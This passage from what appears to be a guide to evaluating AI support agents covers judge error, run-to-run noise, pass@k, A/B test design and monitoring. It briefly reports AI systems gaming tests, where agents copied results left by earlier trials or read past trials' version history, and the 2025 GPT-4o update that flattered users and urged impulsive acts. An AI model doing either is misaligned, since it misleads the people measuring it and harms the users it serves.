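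Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its uncertainty. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't make the comparison safe. On maths questions, the two models' J values were close enough to pass this check, but the judges put Gemma about 4 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. When two versions are nearly equal, even a small judging error can reverse their ranking.

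### People as graders

All of these corrections rely on the human labels being right. Suppose a judge is perfect, but the test set has equal numbers of good and bad replies, and people mislabel 5% of each. The judge will appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. If it then correctly measures a pass rate of 76.5%, the correction will raise that to 79.4%.

Experts also disagree about what counts as good. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that their own projects had already accepted. Most companies should let one expert set the standard, according to hamel.dev. That avoids arguments, but the judge is then built to match the expert's blind spots too, and nobody measures how consistent the expert is.

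Taking the majority label from three analysts, as Nubank does, costs three times as much per case as using one. If each analyst is independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The gain is smaller when a vague rubric leads all three to the same mistake. To find such problems, graders should label the same cases separately before discussing them. For each disagreement, hamel.dev suggests asking which rule would have settled it, adding that rule to the rubric and relabelling the cases it affects.

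Human graders can fail for the same reason as model judges. A person who reads "Your refund is on its way" will probably pass the reply unless the screen also shows that no refund was issued. The company should show graders the outcome next to the transcript and hide which version of the agent produced them, since an engineer who spent two months on the new version may want it to win.

Graders also get tired, and by the 150th conversation of the day they may skim and pass a reply they would have failed that morning. Giving them fewer cases, with everything they need on one screen, leaves time to read each one properly. Repeating a few of the morning's cases in the afternoon would show whether their standard had shifted. If the old version's replies all come first, fatigue affects the new version's grades more, so the two versions' replies should be mixed.

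You and colleagues describe human labelling as slow, costly and inconsistent, which is why teams turn to judges. But without regular human checks, a team can trust a faulty judge for a long time. At Fin, people labelled a sample of conversations and compared their verdicts with those of the judges that check whether the agent follows each company's guidance. The judges were too harsh, and the agent followed the spirit of the rules much better than their scores implied. Fin concluded that without this comparison it would have kept blocking good changes.

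Fin doesn't explain how the harsh verdicts led to blocked changes. If the judges had been equally harsh on both versions, they would have shrunk the difference between the scores without reversing it. Good changes could still have failed if Fin required a minimum score. Or the judges may have penalised the new versions more because those versions departed more often from the exact wording of the rules. A sample drawn only from the production version could reveal that the judges were too harsh, but Fin would need labels from both versions to know whether this was distorting the comparison.

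## Telling a real offline difference from noise

Suppose the graders make no mistakes, and the new support agent passes 145 of 200 tasks while the old one passes 135. This lead of five percentage points could still be luck, because another 200 tasks, or a second run of the same ones, would probably produce a different gap.

### Where the variation comes from

The 200 tasks are only a sample of what customers might ask. A sample with more late parcels and fewer refunds might have suited the old version better.

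The agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, and a small difference between two runs can change the result. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a model that tried twice, at temperature zero, to fix the same issue in Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens (the word fragments models read and write). One run then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the issue.

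*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, included two setups that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts amounted to two runs of the same agent. Even at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

Run-to-run variation matters even more to a team that tests agents on a single job. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They paired each agent with two models, ran each of the six pairings 52 times and scored the resulting programs on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores for the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings'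 averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

A judge may also give the same transcript different verdicts, which the team can measure by judging saved transcripts twice. Repeated judging won't reveal a consistent bias against one version. Finally, a test machine can run out of memory or time and fail a trial that the agent would otherwise have passed.

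### One success or success every time

Running each task several times also shows how consistent an agent is. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a task that the agent passes with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

An agent that passes 75% of the time has a 98% chance of passing at least one of three trials, but only a 42% chance of passing all three.

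pass@k suits products where one good attempt is enough and something can identify it. A coding agent can try five patches and keep one that passes the tests, and a person can choose the best of five slogans. pass^k suits work that has to go right every time, and *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, proposed it for customer service. An individual customer usually gets one trial, so the ordinary pass rate, pass@1, is still the better forecast of how many customers the agent will help. pass^k adds how much of the work it handles dependably.

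A team can't get pass^k for a whole suite by raising the average pass rate to the power *k*. An agent that averages 75% has a pass^3 of 42% if it has a 75% chance of passing each task, but 75% if it always passes three-quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass rate of 34.4%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five trials and 0.5% every time. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time.

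The team therefore estimates pass^k for each task and averages the results. If a task passed *c* of *n* trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. With four successes in five trials, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%.

### The margin of error

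Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger pool. The *standard error* describes how far the measured pass rate would typically fall from the rate over the whole pool. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result. A version that passes 70% of 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

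If the old and new versions each ran on a different set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 4.6 points. Running both on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on individual questions.

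A *paired* comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each task. Suppose only the new version passes 20 of the tasks and only the old one passes 10, so that they disagree on 30 of the 200, or 15%. If *d* is the share of disagreements and *δ* is the difference in pass rates, the standard error is

SE = √((*d* − *δ*²)/*n*) = √((0.15 − 0.05²)/200),

or about 2.7 points.

| Result | Standard error | 95% interval |
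|---|---|---|
| One version passes 70% | 3.2 points | 63.6% to 76.4% |
| 5-point gain, separate tasks | 4.6 points | −4.0 to +14.0 points |
| 5-point gain, same tasks | 2.7 points | −0.3 to +10.3 points |

Even the paired interval barely includes zero. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 30 tosses would split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about one time in ten. But the team shouldn't conclude that the change did nothing, because the interval also includes a ten-point gain.

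It is better to work out the necessary number of tasks beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula comes to roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²)/*δ*²

when each version runs once per task. With 15% disagreement, a five-point gain takes about 460 tasks, and a two-point gain takes about 2,900. If the versions ran on separate tasks, the five-point gain would take about 1,300 for each.

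Published leaderboards rarely make it easy to count disagreements, but the paired standard error can be estimated without that count. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, with one run per task, the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model's score. On a 500-task benchmark where the leaders score about 80%, that is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points could easily be luck.

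A team that tries many versions is also more likely to find one that looks better by chance. If it tests 20 useless prompt changes independently, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts for this by counting every comparison the team made, including those it might prefer not to report. The team can also test the winning version on new tasks.

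### More trials or more tasks

Running more trials per task reduces the error from the agent's inconsistency, but not the error from the choice of tasks, because the team is still testing the agent on the same 200 tasks.

The 11.5% disagreement in *WatchPoint* gives an idea of how much repetition could help. Suppose two runs of the same support agent also disagree on 11.5% of tasks, and the new version is as inconsistent as the old. Run-to-run variation then accounts for 0.115 of the 0.1475 under the square root above, and differences between tasks account for the other 0.0325. With *K* trials of each version per task, the standard error becomes

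SE = √((0.0325 + 0.115/*K*)/200).

If the measured gain stayed at five points, the results would be:

| Trials per task, each version | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | −0.3 to +10.3 points |
| 3 | 1.9 points | +1.3 to +8.7 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | +1.7 to +8.3 points |
| Unlimited | 1.3 points | +2.5 to +7.5 points |

Three trials per task would be enough for the confidence interval to exclude zero here, and more than five would add little precision. A trial on a new task reduces the standard error more than a repeat of an old one. Running each version once on 1,000 tasks takes as many trials as running it five times on 200, but gives a standard error of 1.2 points instead of 1.7. However, somebody has to write and check the 800 extra tasks, while repeating the old ones takes only computing time.

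Wang found that run-to-run variation usually accounts for most of the noise in paired comparisons, so repeating runs is worthwhile. In one example, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point ran on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, they differed by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five successive stages of training raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

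When only the tasks in the suite matter, as with a set of regression tests, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, each version of a typical agent needs about 9 complete runs of the benchmark. Detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36 runs, or 18,000 trials, per version. A gain established this way may still not carry over to other tasks.

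Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as an easier way to get consistent results, because it changes the agent's behaviour and may make the differences between tasks larger. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, a model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Testing an agent at one temperature therefore may not show how well it will perform if it ships at another.

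### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each task was chosen independently. Suppose the 200 tasks are 40 situations, each written in five ways. If the agent either passes or fails all five versions of each situation, the suite contains only 40 independent results, and the standard error at a 70% pass rate is 7.2 points instead of 3.2.

Real groups usually fall between those extremes. Miller's *clustered* standard error measures how far results within a group move together:

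SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*).

*s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks *i* and *j* in the same group. If two related tasks both score above average or both below, their term in the sum is positive and the standard error grows. To compare two versions, the team applies the same method to the differences between their scores. In Miller's measurements on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one.

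Repeated trials of one task are also a group. A team that runs 200 tasks five times each should average the five results for each task before calculating the standard error, because treating all 1,000 results as independent would make the score look far too precise. If the tasks themselves come in groups, the team still has to use those averages to calculate a standard error clustered by group.

### The machines that run the test

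Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much the test machines alone can change a score. Engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a trial as soon as it exceeded the processor and memory allowance recommended for its task. The loosest had no cap, and its score was six points higher than the strictest setting's.

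Tripling the strict resource limit cut the share of trials that failed because of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but did not clearly change the success rate, since most of the interrupted trials would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 percentage points, while success rose by almost four. The agent could now use approaches that had previously run out of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which can use up the memory before they write any solution code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

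The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of a leaderboard lead of less than three points unless the test setups are known to match.

Both versions should run on the same machines, but a tight memory limit can still favour the version that uses less memory, so the limits should resemble those in production. Anthropic's staff have also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they have not measured this. Alternating between the old and new versions during the test would spread such slowdowns across both.

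Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks are scored. According to Epoch AI, such problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that passed 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from about 67% to 71% on all 500.

### Leftovers from earlier trials

Running more trials can make the problem worse when they share an environment, as they did in the internal tests where Claude read the version history of earlier trials. Each trial may leave more for the next to find. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, reports a similar case. An agent running in Claude Code could not generate the data it needed, so it searched the file system, found five directories from earlier runs and copied their results.

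Files and other state left over from earlier trials can lower scores too. If one trial fills the disk and the next 20 fail because of it, the team has seen one fault, but the usual formula treats it as 20 independent failures.

The grader can also leave behind changes that affect later grading. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this in 4,320 runs of tau-bench. To work out the correct final state, the benchmark's grading function reset the database and ran the reference solution, but it never restored the agent's version. The first grade was unaffected because the function had already recorded the agent's result. Chen's own software graded each run again after the conversation ended and often compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that did nothing except say goodbye could pass the database check.

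When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction also moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place (98.0%) to third (64.4%) and put Qwen3.7-Plus first (73.1%).

The 95% margin of error on the 28.8-point drop was about ten points, because the thousands of runs covered only 30 tasks. Treating every run as independent would have given a margin of about 1.4 points.

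### When the agent passes almost everything

A pass rate near 100% suits a regression suite but leaves little room to show improvement. If the old version passes 196 of 200 tasks, a new version that fixes all four failures and breaks nothing gains only two points. That result could be luck, because four changes that were each as random as a coin toss would all go the same way one time in eight. Reaching the usual 5% significance level would take at least six fixes and no new failures.

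*SimGuide* (2026) shows the same problem in a test of agents that plan around a user's preferences. Its benchmark distinguished the two designs in all five comparisons when the agents used Llama 3.3 70B, but in only two of the five with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude, most designs got perfect scores on most tasks. Reporting how many tasks already have a perfect score makes the problem easy to see.

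*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest achievable score. That score may be below 100% if some tasks are faulty. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them, perhaps because the tests were too weak or because the models had copied the answers.

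Harder tasks can help, and so can more detailed scoring. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored existing runs of eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the contest scores separated the top ten agents, but all ten tied when scored only on whether they beat the median human. For a support agent that resolves nearly every task, the team could compare the number of turns or the cost per resolved conversation.

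A test can also miss an improvement because its tasks are too short. Anthropic reports that Qodo's coding tests, which gave the model one attempt at each problem, did not clearly show the gains of Claude Opus 4.5 and that these became clear only after Qodo built a new evaluation in which the model worked as an agent. Anthropic is describing its own model, but the account is plausible because small gains in accuracy per step compound over a long task.

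## Running an A/B test on an agent

Suppose the company's new support agent did well in offline tests, and the company wants to know whether it resolves more real conversations. If the company switched everyone to the new version and the resolution rate rose from last month to this month, the cause might be something else, such as the end of a delivery strike. If customers chose which version to use, a difference in resolution rates could arise because people who try new software may be more patient.

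An A/B test randomly assigns each customer to one version of the agent. The assignment doesn't depend on how angry customers are or what they bought, so the two groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody has measured. Both versions also run at the same time, so both groups experience the same strikes and holidays. If the groups' resolution rates differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the new version caused the difference. This holds only if the version one group gets doesn't affect the other group, which can be hard to ensure with an agent.

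### The hypothesis and the unit of randomisation

The team starts by writing down what it expects and why. It might write, "The new version reads the customer's earlier messages, so it will stop asking for details they have already given, and the resolution rate will rise by at least one percentage point." If the resolution rate rises but the agent still asks for those details as often as before, the explanation is probably wrong.

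Next, the team chooses what to randomise.

| Unit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Gives the most data | Two versions share a conversation, so nobody can tell which one resolved it |
| Conversation | Each conversation has one version | A returning customer may meet both |
| User | Each customer's history involves only one version | Fewer independent units, and the company has to recognise returning customers |
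| Customer organisation | Colleagues share one version and one set of settings | Very few units, and the largest clients can dominate the result |

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes A/B tests of a software agent. Each test ran for two to three weeks and randomised by conversation, so a user kept the same version when returning to an old conversation but could get a different one in a new conversation. Randomising by user is safer for a support agent that remembers its customers. A company that sells its agent to other businesses may have to randomise by business if the change affects settings that a whole support team shares. A company with 40 clients would then have only 40 independent units, however many conversations those clients produce.

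### One primary metric and its guardrails

The team chooses one primary metric before the test starts, because picking the metric with the best result afterwards makes a false win much more likely. Fin uses its resolution rate, which can rise even when the agent helps no additional customers. Suppose 700 of 1,000 conversations count as resolved and 250 go to a human. If the company hides the button for reaching a human, 50 of those 250 customers may give up and leave. If the system counts those departures as resolutions, the rate rises from 70% to 75%.

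Fin acknowledges this problem and judges each test on a wider set of measures: confirmed resolutions, negative feedback, customer satisfaction, response time, cost, unsupported statements, how well the agent follows each client's guidance, and the length and formatting of answers. Making a human harder to reach raises resolution but lowers satisfaction. Ignoring a client's rules about when to hand over to a human also raises resolution, but it reduces the client's trust.

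Fin never knowingly ships a change that lowers the resolution rate or increases hallucinations (unsupported statements). Other trade-offs are a matter of judgement. For example, Fin has held back changes that clearly improved the resolution rate because its judges found other problems in the conversations, such as worse handovers to human staff.

Each guardrail metric needs a limit on how far it may worsen. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, recommends deciding before the test how large a worsening would matter. If the limit is a one-point drop in satisfaction, the new version should pass only when the confidence interval excludes a larger drop. "No significant drop" is much weaker evidence, because a small test could miss a serious one. Even a version that passes could still lower satisfaction by half a point, or cause harm that the live metrics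 don't record.

### How many conversations the test needs

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a widely used rule of thumb for the number of observations in each arm:

*n* = 16 × variance / (difference)².

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level. For a yes/no result such as resolution, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.21 at a rate of 70%. Detecting a one-point change therefore takes 16 × 0.21 / 0.01², or 33,600 conversations per arm. Detecting a five-point change takes about 1,340.

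This assumes that conversations are independent. If the team randomises by user and each user has *m* conversations, it should multiply the result by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between one user's conversations. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so the one-point test needs 60,480 conversations per arm, from about 12,100 users. The table assumes the company has 2,000 conversations a day and splits them equally.

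| Difference to detect | Conversations per user | Conversations per arm | Days for both arms | Rounded up to whole weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 1,344 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 point | 1 | 33,600 | 34 | 5 |
| 2 points | 5 | 15,120 | 16 | 3 |
| 1 point | 5 | 60,480 | 61 | 9 |

It is easy to ignore the correlation and plan too short a test. Zhou and colleagues describe a test that the simple formula sized at one week on 10% of traffic, but that needed four weeks.

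Extending a test helps less if the same people keep coming back. With ten conversations per user instead of five, the multiplier rises to 2.8 and the test needs about 94,000 conversations per arm. The team should therefore choose a duration, measure how often users returned over a past period of the same length, and then check whether the test would be large enough.

Nine weeks is a long time to run a test to detect a one-point difference. The company could settle for detecting a two-point difference, or use CUPED, which removes some of the noise using data on each customer from before the test. Rydberg says CUPED can roughly halve the required sample. It should help less with support customers who have no earlier conversations.

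### Ramping up and checking the split

After any hidden run, Fin sends 1% of traffic to a change, then more, with health checks at each step. At the hypothetical company, 1% is 20 conversations a day, which is enough to notice that the agent keeps crashing but far too few to measure resolution. Once the checks pass, an equal split between the old and new versions gives the fastest answer. If only 10% of conversations went to the new version, the one-point test would need about 187,000 independent conversations in total instead of 67,200.

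Ramping up the new version's share of traffic during the test can make it look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose the two versions are equally good, but a warehouse problem keeps the resolution rate at 60% in the first week, when the new version gets 10% of traffic. In the second week, the rate recovers to 70% and the new version gets half the traffic. Over both weeks, the new version scores 68.3% and the old one 63.6%, because most of the new version's conversations came from the better week. The team can avoid this by counting only conversations that start after the split stops changing.

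The team then checks that users were split as intended. With 24,192 users, an equal split should put about 12,096 in each arm. If one arm has 12,400 and the other 11,792, something is probably broken, because a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 tests. Perhaps the new version starts slowly and the software logs users only after the first reply, so the most impatient users leave that arm before they are counted. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* treats such a *sample ratio mismatch* as a failed health check that makes the test invalid. The team should count users rather than conversations for this check, because a better agent may change how often people come back.

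The team should also confirm that the versions differ only as intended. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes offline comparisons in which an agent's memory system saved notes that nothing read, so both arms ran without memory. In another comparison, memory seemed to add 37 percentage points on a knowledge test, but the researchers had fixed a fault in reading the answers in only one arm. With the same code in both arms, the gain was one point. A live test can go wrong in the same ways, and reading a few transcripts from each arm might reveal the problem.

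### Looking at the result once

Fin runs its tests in whole weeks because Monday's customers differ from Saturday's. The simplest valid analysis is to check the result once, at the planned end of the test.

Teams often check every morning and stop as soon as the difference is significant. The measured difference fluctuates as data arrives, so each check is another chance for it to appear significant by luck. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated experiments with no true effect. A single check at the end gave a false positive 5.1% of the time, but stopping at the first significant result in 100 checks did so 37.6% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found a similar rate, about 35%, with checks after every ten respondents.

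A team that wants to check results before an A/B test ends can use a *sequential test*, which requires stronger evidence at the early checks. A *group sequential* test fixes the schedule of checks in advance. According to Spotify's *What Makes a Good Sample Size Calculator?*, one common type increases the maximum sample size by only a few percent. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) applied a group sequential design to about 2,000 experiments at Meta. The average duration fell from 14 days to 8, although a test that never reached a stopping threshold could run for 17. They allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, and a stricter limit would probably save less time.

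Their design checks daily from day five, so a test could end before its first weekend. A support team could instead check at the end of each whole week. The team also has to act on the result. Perini and colleagues warn that ignoring a signal to abandon a change and collecting more data creates extra chances of a false win. Tests that stop early on a win also tend to exaggerate its size, because a lucky streak helps trigger the stop.

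*Always-valid* tests let the team check the results at any time but need much more data. One common method needs 2.5 times the fixed sample, according to *Accurate Sample Size for Always-Valid Inference* (Schultzberg, 2026). That would raise the maximum for the one-point test from 33,600 to 84,000 independent conversations per arm, though many tests would stop sooner. Spotify says in *What is Always-Valid Inference?* that it defaults to group sequential tests because it can usually predict its traffic.

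Some peeking at the data during an A/B test is harmless. Spotify's *Fixed-Power Designs* shows that a team can start without a planned sample size, estimate the required size from the data so far, and stop once it has enough. The team decides when to stop based on how noisy the data is, not the size of the effect.

### Many metrics and many subgroups

If the company tested five independent metrics at the 5% threshold and would ship the new version when any one of them improved, a change that has no effect would have a 23% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of metrics, so each metric would have to pass at 1%.

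Adding guardrails, however, can't create more false wins if the company ships only when the primary metric improves and every guardrail passes. But it can block more good changes. If ten independent guardrails each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, 40% of tests of harmless changes would set off at least one guardrail.

Checking many subgroups creates the same risk of false positives as checking many metrics. Examining 20 countries separately is as likely to turn up a false difference as testing 20 useless prompt changes offline. A surprising gain among Portuguese customers might be real, but the team should look for it again in a new test, with that group chosen in advance, before building a separate Portuguese version.

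### How often a win is real

Spotify counts a test as a win only if at least one success metric improves significantly and no metric, including the guardrails, gets worse. About 12% of tests win in the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments. Many of those tests are of technical updates that nobody expected to improve the product, so the rate doesn't mean that 88% of ideas failed.

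Spotify attributes its rollback rate of about 42% to regressions in secondary metrics. Rydberg gives the same explanation but later says the 42% also includes changes that failed to improve their target. The share of changes that did harm may therefore be lower, and some regressions may be false alarms. A team that looked only at its primary metric would still have missed many of the regressions.

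Spotify learned something it could use from about 64% of its experiments, whether the result was a win, a regression or a well-measured lack of effect. The other experiments were invalid, ended early or had too little data.

A low success rate makes each win less trustworthy. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) calculate the share of significant improvements that are false. If *s* is the share of changes that truly help and the rest have no effect, then for a test with 80% power at the usual 5% level it is

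0.025(1 − *s*) / [0.025(1 − *s*) + 0.8*s*].

The formula uses 0.025 because only half of the false positives look like improvements. If 12% of changes truly help, about 19% of the apparent wins are false. Lowering the significance level from 5% to 1% cuts that share to about 4%, but the one-point test then needs about 49,000 independent conversations per arm instead of 33,600. Fin also uses a stricter significance level than 5% because it runs experiments continuously.

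Small tests with spectacular results deserve the most suspicion. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors to one page became customers, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to another. The apparent gain was 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. They estimate that the test had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic effect. Even if a third of such ideas worked, a significant result from a test this weak would be false 63% of the time. If a new support agent appears to raise resolution by 20 points, the team should check for logging errors before trusting the result.

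### Memory, queues and other links between the arms

If an agent has memory, one version can affect the other's results. Suppose the new version records that a customer prefers replacements to refunds, and the customer's next conversation goes to the old version. If the old version reads that note, the control group benefits from the treatment and the measured difference shrinks. A wrong note could instead make the control group do worse and inflate the difference. Randomising by user and keeping separate memory stores prevents both problems.

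Such *carryover* can also affect the next test, because customers' habits and stored memories persist after the current one ends. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) describes a simple precaution, randomising on the user's ID combined with the experiment's ID. This reshuffles users for each new test, so former treatment users fall about equally into both arms. The old memories still exist, and the company may want to delete any that the new version shouldn't have access to.

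If both arms share the same staff, they can affect each other even when every customer meets only one version. Suppose each arm handles 1,000 conversations a day. The old version passes 25% of them to humans and the new one passes 35%, so staff receive 600 a day. If they can handle only 550, the queue grows by 50 a day and customers in both arms wait longer. Satisfaction may then fall equally in both, and the guardrail will show no difference. After a full release, the new version would pass 700 conversations a day to staff, and the queue would grow by 150 a day. *Operational Dosage* (2024) studies this kind of interference in services with limited capacity and finds that it can also change a test's power to detect an effect.

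Limited stock has a similar effect. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) gives the example of a booking site, where a listing booked by one customer may be unavailable to the next. If the new support agent is quicker to offer replacement kettles, it may use up the stock and leave the old agent's customers with only refunds. The difference between the arms then exaggerates the new agent's benefit, because after a full release there would be no other group to take kettles from.

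The company can give each arm its own staff and stock, in proportion to its traffic. It could also switch the whole service between versions at random, perhaps every hour. But a two-week test would then have only 336 periods to compare, and a queue from one hour may carry over into the next. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) notes that standard methods usually assume no such carryover, so the switching design needs an analysis that accounts for it.

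### Model updates during the test

A provider could change its model during a nine-week test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints, the addresses through which software calls a model, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first piece of its reply. They found 37 suspected unannounced changes, 34 of them to models with publicly available weights, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate, a change would occur during about one in seven nine-week tests, but the rate varied greatly between providers, and no provider confirmed what had happened.

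If both arms use the same model and the provider updates it during the test, the update reaches both at once. The comparison stays fair, but the result is an average over two versions of the model. If the arms use different models, an update may change only one of them, and the team could credit its own work for the provider's improvement.

Changes can also come from the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three problems in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made the agent lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. From 16 to 20 April, a prompt that limited the length of its replies hurt coding quality. A four-week test of a Claude Code plug-in that began on 16 March would have spanned the bug's introduction, the return to the original reasoning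 effort and the bug's fix. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block a model update until it meets the company's standards. These checks work only for updates the company can decline. To detect silent updates, the team can run a small fixed set of tasks on both versions of the agent every day, keep a log of its own releases and plot the difference between the arms over time. If the difference jumps on the same day as the results on the fixed tasks change, the team should analyse the periods before and after that day separately or restart the test.

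### When the new version is faster or slower

A new model usually changes the agent's speed as well as its answers. *Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2026) reports an A/B test at ByteDance of a model that suggests code edits. The new model's median response time was 39% lower and users accepted 9.6% more lines, but the share of suggestions they accepted rose only slightly, from 23.8% to 24.0%. The extra lines may have come from the speed, the suggestions themselves or both.

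Users don't always rate faster replies higher. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each reply to begin. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful, but the delay did not change how people used the assistant. The participants had assigned tasks to finish, so they were less free to give up than a customer would be.

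In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied chatbot users who were free to leave. On a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Slower replies also made people less likely to continue in 4.4 million everyday exchanges with ChatGPT. How an answer appeared on the screen affected visitors' votes even more. The same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. A team that starts serving stored answers to save money could therefore get lower ratings for the same text if the answers appear all at once.

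A long wait could inflate the support agent's resolution rate, because some customers would leave without sending another message and the company would count their cases as resolved. Tracking confirmed resolutions and repeat contacts would help the company detect this.

If the team only needs to decide whether to release the new version, it can test the model and its speed together, since customers will get both. To learn which one matters, it can add a third arm that delays the faster version to match the slower one. At 2,000 conversations a day, adding this arm would lengthen the test from nine weeks to 13.

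## What A/B tests miss and what monitoring adds

An A/B test compares two versions only on what the team measures, and only while the test runs. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update

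Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model praised users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

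OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release:

| Evidence | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results, including on behaviour | No launch evaluation measured sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version, judging by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | No measure separated useful answers from flattering ones |
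| Expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style | By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

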